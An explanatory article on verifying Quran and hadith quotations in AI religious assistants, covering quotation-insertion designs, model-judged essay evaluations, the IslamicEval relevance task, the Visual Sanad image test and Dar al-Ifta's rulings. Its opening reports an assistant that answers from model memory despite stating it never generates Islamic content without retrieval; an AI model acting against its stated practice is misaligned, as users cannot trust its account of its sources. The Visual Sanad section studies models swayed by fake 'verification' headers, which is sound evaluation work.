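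Elnawasany's assistant used to get hadith from a community service, which proved unreliable, and now has its own server with more than 50,000 hadith from 17 collections. When its sources don't cover a question, the assistant answers from the model's memory, despite its stated principle of never generating Islamic content without retrieval.

### One answer in three designs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the basic beliefs and duties of Islam. The answer uses three quotations:

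- Verse 112:3, correctly quoted: لَمْ يَلِدْ وَلَمْ يُولَدْ ("He does not beget, nor was He begotten").
- Verse 112:1, with *wahid* instead of *ahad*.
- The hadith of the five pillars, attributed to al-Bukhari but with alms left out. It has no tag.

The table shows what would reach the reader if each design covered only the Quran, as the Quran Validator does:

| Quotation | Insertion | Tag and check | Free quotation |
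|---|---|---|---|
| 112:3, correct | Correct text | Correct text | Correct text |
| 112:1, with *wahid* | Correct text, because the model gives only the reference | Corrected or flagged | Wrong text |
| Hadith without alms | Wrong text | Wrong text | Wrong text |

With insertion, the software supplies the verse text, so the model can't write *wahid* in it by mistake. The model could still give the wrong reference, such as 112:4, and the software would then insert the exact text of the wrong verse.

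The tag-and-check method depends on the software finding the misquoted verse. If the model omits the tag, the original Quran Validator can still compare the text with similar verses and warn that it may be 112:1. In untagged text, the PHP version recognises only complete verses that match exactly or after normalisation, so it would miss the error unless the verse followed a phrase such as "Allah says". Neither version would detect the missing alms.

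With free quotation, a successful search makes both errors less likely, but nothing stops errors the model still makes from reaching the reader.

Fanar-Sadiq could handle the same verse in two ways, depending on the question. If a user asks what 112:1 says, the system should use the verse lookup. A broad question about Islamic beliefs would probably go to the general-knowledge route, where the model writes the answer from retrieved documents. Insertion therefore protects users most when they already know which verse they want.

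A developer could extend that protection to broad questions by having the model cite the retrieved verses by number. The same method could work for hadith, since Ansari's search already returns each hadith's collection and number, which software could use to insert the stored wording. The software wouldn't have to decide whether a different wording was an acceptable variant, because the model would have chosen one record.

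## What can a correct quotation still get wrong?

A quotation can match the standard text letter for letter and still mislead. The verse may not support the claim beside it, the next verse may change its meaning, or a hadith may be in a respected collection even though scholars consider it weak. A program that only compares texts can't detect these problems, and inserting the stored text of a verse doesn't prevent them.

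### Genuine verses that don't support the claim

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an essay in which the Arabic model Fanar cited verse 2:282 as evidence that men and women are equal as witnesses. The verse concerns witnesses to a debt and requires two men or, if there aren't two, one man and two women. Some Muslims argue that this rule applies only to financial contracts, so a writer could still defend equal testimony in other matters, but would need an argument beyond the verse itself. If Fanar had quoted 2:282 in full, the quotation would have passed a text check.

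This kind of error is harder to notice than an irrelevant verse. When Meta AI answered a request about prayer with 8:17, which is about a battle, anyone who read the verse could see the problem. Verse 2:282 is on the right subject, so a reader has to compare the verse with the claim in the essay to find the error.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Mushtaq and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a study of medical answers from language models, which found that 50–90% of the answers weren't fully supported by their own citations.

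*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* found that AI answers occasionally gave rulings without any verse, hadith or scholar to support them. A quotation checker would have nothing to check in such an answer, so a developer who counted only wrong quotations would record no errors.

### Quotations that stop too soon

Cutting verse 4:43 off after "prayer" turns a rule against praying while drunk into a ban on prayer. IslamicEval's requirement that a quotation contain the complete verse excludes this quotation, but a complete verse can mislead in the same way. Verse 107:4 reads, in full, "So woe to those who pray". The sentence continues in 107:5, which limits this to those who are heedless of their prayer. Similarly, 103:2 says that humanity is in loss, and 103:3 makes an exception for those who believe and do good.

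If a model gave the reference 107:4, an assistant that inserts stored text would print the verse without error. The simplest protection would be to show the neighbouring verses too. A developer could also list the verses whose sentence continues into the next one, and have the software add the rest of the sentence. For cuts within a verse, the pause marks in printed Qurans would help, since some of them show where reciters should not stop, though they don't cover every bad place to end a quotation.

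An answer can also attribute a correct quotation to the wrong speaker. In Quran 79:24, Pharaoh says "I am your lord, the most high," and is condemned for it. An answer that introduced these words with "God Almighty said" would contain a serious error, but a program that accepts excerpts would still find a perfect match.

A match doesn't show that a hadith is reliable. Al-Bukhari and Muslim set out to include only authentic hadith in their two collections, but the other four of the Six Books contain some that scholars grade as weak. A checker can display a scholar's grade if its database has one, but it can't work out the grade from the wording. In one type of *IslamicMMLU* question, models choose a hadith's grade from options such as authentic, good and weak. This tests whether they remember the grade, but not whether they would mention it when quoting the hadith.

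### Using a language model to check whole essays

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to catch such errors with another language model. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars, covering law, Quran interpretation, hadith, theology and conduct, and asked GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar to write an essay on each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then judged the 150 essays. It had tools to fetch Quran verses, search the web and extract text from web pages.

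For every reference it found, o3 recorded whether the evidence confirmed it, partly confirmed it, refuted it or left it unverified. It also scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria, four of which concern general writing quality. A second program compared the three essays on each topic and picked the best and worst on clarity, Islamic accuracy, tone and depth, making 200 comparisons in all:

| | GPT-4o | Ansari | Fanar |
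|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six scores | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.04 |
| Islamic accuracy | 3.93 | 3.68 | 2.76 |
| Citations and use of sources | 3.38 | 3.32 | 1.82 |
| Times judged best | 84 | 116 | 0 |
| Times judged worst | 4 | 3 | 193 |

All three models did worse on citations than on accuracy. Fanar did worst by far, but the test didn't suit it because the prompt was in English and the version tested had only nine billion parameters.

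This method can find omissions that comparing wording cannot. One essay said that sacrificing an animal at Eid al-Adha is recommended but not obligatory. That is the majority view, but the Hanafi school considers the sacrifice obligatory, so o3 marked the claim as only partly confirmed.

But o3 only partly identified the error in another essay, which attributed "To you your religion, to me mine" to 29:46. The model correctly rejected the reference and called the words a misquotation, but didn't note that they are a fair translation of 109:6. A search of the whole Quran would probably have shown that the main error was the verse number.

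### How reliable is a model as a judge?

In the evaluation, GPT-4o had the higher average score for Islamic accuracy, but Ansari's essay was rated the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics in the direct comparisons. Both results could be right only if GPT-4o did much better on the other eight topics. Even if the two had tied on the 42, GPT-4o would have needed an average lead of about 1.6 points out of 5 on the other eight to finish 0.25 points ahead overall. It's more likely that at least one of the two methods is unreliable.

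OpenAI makes both o3 and GPT-4o, which is another reason for caution. The judge wasn't told which assistant wrote each essay, but a model may still favour a style similar to its own. Mushtaq and colleagues plan to add judges from other companies.

The researchers didn't measure o3's agreement with experts. One person reviewed its output and saw no need for changes, and they describe its judgements as consistently accurate to the best of their knowledge. This is weak evidence, because someone who sees a verdict before forming an opinion is more likely to accept it. The researchers recommend having three to five scholars from different schools and regions assess each topic, but leave this to future work.

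The 2:282 example contains a questionable judgement. Fanar's citation linked to 65:2 instead, and o3 rejected that verse as unrelated because it concerns divorce and not testimony. The verse does concern divorce, but it also tells believers to call two just witnesses and to give testimony for God's sake. The rejection was correct because the verse doesn't establish that men and women are equal as witnesses. The stated reason was still wrong, although the researchers say they double-checked the rejected references.

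A published comparison of models and Islamic scholars at judging whether a verse supports a claim seems hard to find. The closest is a check by Bhatia and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 79% of 200 answers. But GPT-4.1 had a short reference answer to compare with each response. Judging whether a verse supports a claim is probably harder, because nobody supplies the right interpretation in advance.

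The comparison would also be of little use unless scholars agreed with each other. In the 2025 competition's question-answering task, the three specialists judged how well passages answered a question, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. If experts disagree this much, a model that differs from one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### The relevance task in IslamicEval 2026

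IslamicEval added a test of relevance in 2026. According to the competition's page for *subtask 4*, each system receives a question, a chatbot's answer and the exact position of every citation in it. The system then labels each citation as relevant or non-relevant. Annotators had used four labels, which the organisers reduced to two:

| Annotators' label | Label in the competition |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Relevant |
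| Indirect answer | Non-relevant |
| Relevant but no answer | Non-relevant |
| Non-relevant | Non-relevant |

This is a strict definition. The Quran doesn't mention tobacco, for example, but scholars who forbid smoking often cite 2:195, which tells people not to bring about their own destruction. The verse is only an indirect answer to a question about smoking, so it would probably count as non-relevant, although many Muslims would consider it a reasonable citation.

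The definition also doesn't cover Fanar's error. If a user asked what the Quran says about women as witnesses, 2:282 would answer the question directly, so a system should label it relevant. The essay's claim about the verse would still be wrong. Subtask 4 tests whether a citation fits the question, so a checker would need a separate test of whether the citation supports the answer.

The organisers calculate macro F1 for each question and then average the results, so a mistake costs more in an answer with few citations. Suppose half the citations in an answer are relevant, and a system makes one mistake:

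| Citations in the answer | The mistake | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Labels the non-relevant one as relevant | 0.33 |
| 10 | Labels one of the five relevant ones as non-relevant | 0.90 |

The organisers also score Quran and hadith citations separately, which leaves even fewer citations in each calculation.

As of early December 2026, the dataset's size, the annotators' agreement and the teams' scores seem hard to find. The agreement figure will matter as much as the scores. Merging three labels into one removes disagreements such as whether a verse is off topic or merely unhelpful. Annotators must still distinguish direct answers from indirect ones, which could be the hardest distinction to agree on.

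### Wrong references in convincing pictures

Many people see Quran quotations in images, on posters and in messaging apps. *Visual Sanad* (October 2026) tests whether AI models that can read images accept a genuine English verse shown with the wrong reference. It pairs each of 100 verses with its true reference and three false ones: a nearby verse, a more distant verse in the same surah, and a verse with similar words in another surah. Each pair appears in six images, some plain, some with a decorative pattern, and some with a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation" or the more neutral "Verified Citation Record".

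Three quarters of the 2,400 images therefore have a false reference. The table gives results for eight of the 12 models:

| Model | False references accepted | True references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.72% | 0.17% |
| GPT-4o | 14.89% | 1.67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.94% | 0.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.17% | 35.67% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.56% | 10.83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.00% | 1.50% |
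| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.17% | 0.33% |

The four lowest-ranked models, whose weights anyone can download, were poor at telling true references from false ones. MiniCPM-V approved almost every reference, usually with high confidence. Every model copied the displayed reference correctly in at least 99.8% of the images, so misreading doesn't explain the poor results.

GPT-4o accepted only 2.83% of the distant verses from the same surah, but 17.67% of the nearby verses and 24.17% of the similar ones from other surahs. It seems to have been able to place a verse roughly, but not always to identify its number.

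Decoration and headers changed how often some models accepted the false references, though not always in the same direction. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 51.33% in plain images, 66.33% in decorated ones, and 34.00% under the Islamic header. InternVL3.5-38B accepted 68.67% in plain images and 89.33% under either the Islamic or the neutral header. Since both headers had the same effect on InternVL3.5-38B, it was probably responding to the claim of verification rather than to anything Islamic.

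GPT-4o's error rate rose from 13.00% on plain images to 17.33% on images with decoration and a neutral header. That is 13 more errors in 300 images, a much smaller difference than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

The researchers also told the models not to treat religious-looking borders or verification headers as evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B then accepted fewer false references (43.17%) but rejected more true ones (46.00%). The warning made it reject more references overall without making it better at recognising correct ones.

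A text lookup would solve most of this. The models can read the quotation and the reference, so ordinary software could fetch the verse and compare it with the quotation. *Visual Sanad* recommends doing this, or refusing to judge when no lookup is possible. The test used only English text in images the researchers made, so it doesn't show how well models read Arabic with full diacritics from a blurry screenshot.

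### Dar al-Ifta's objections

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta has forbidden Muslims to rely entirely on AI for the meaning of the Quran, Aaj News reported in *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (28 January 2026). Looking up a quotation can't resolve this objection. According to iAfrica, the institution said that AI systems don't truly comprehend the text, combine sources that may be contradictory or distorted, and follow no established method of interpretation. It also said that no scholar supervises the result and that users can't verify it.

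The ruling, as quoted by Sada El-Balad, also sets out who may interpret the Quran. An interpreter must know Arabic grammar, word formation and rhetoric, partly because a change in a word's ending can change the meaning. The interpreter must also have sound belief, sincere intentions and good character. A more accurate model might meet some of the knowledge requirements, but better test scores can't show that it has sincere intentions.

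A separate ruling, Dar Al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, says that Muslims may not rely on AI for a fatwa, an answer to a question about Islamic law. One reason is that some rulings depend on local custom and the asker's circumstances. The ruling accepts AI in principle but says that no current application has the flexibility of a qualified scholar, which leaves open the possibility that a future one might.

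Dr Ahmed Abdel-Azim, a fatwa official at Dar al-Ifta, told Sada El-Balad that people may use AI as a preliminary aid for religious questions if a trusted scholar reviews the result.

### The case for grounded assistants

Developers of assistants that look up their sources can answer some of these objections. *Ansari*, for example, gives its model passages from chosen collections, and readers can look up the references themselves. Ansari averaged 94.2% on *IslamicMMLU* across the Quran, hadith and Islamic law, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Its developers acknowledge that such a small lead may not last.

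Their strongest argument is that people already ask chatbots religious questions, so an assistant that shows its sources is safer than one that answers from memory. Dar al-Ifta could accept this and still say that nobody should rely on either kind of assistant for interpretation.

A text check answers Dar al-Ifta's objections only in part:

| Objection | What a text check can do |
|---|---|
| Users can't verify the answer | Confirm the wording and reference of each quotation, but not the explanation |
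| The sources are mixed and unreliable | Make sure that quotations come from a trusted edition |
| AI doesn't understand the text | Nothing |
| AI has no recognised method of interpretation | Nothing |
| No scholar supervises the answer | Save a scholar time on checking quotations |
| AI can't take account of custom and circumstances | Nothing |

The explanation in an answer matters even when the sources are sound. Some *IslamicMMLU* questions have four correct answers, one from each of the main Sunni schools of law, but the answers aren't labeled by school. On these questions, Ansari tended to choose the Shafi'i answer. A Hanafi user could therefore receive accurate quotations and a legitimate ruling without learning that their own school rules differently.
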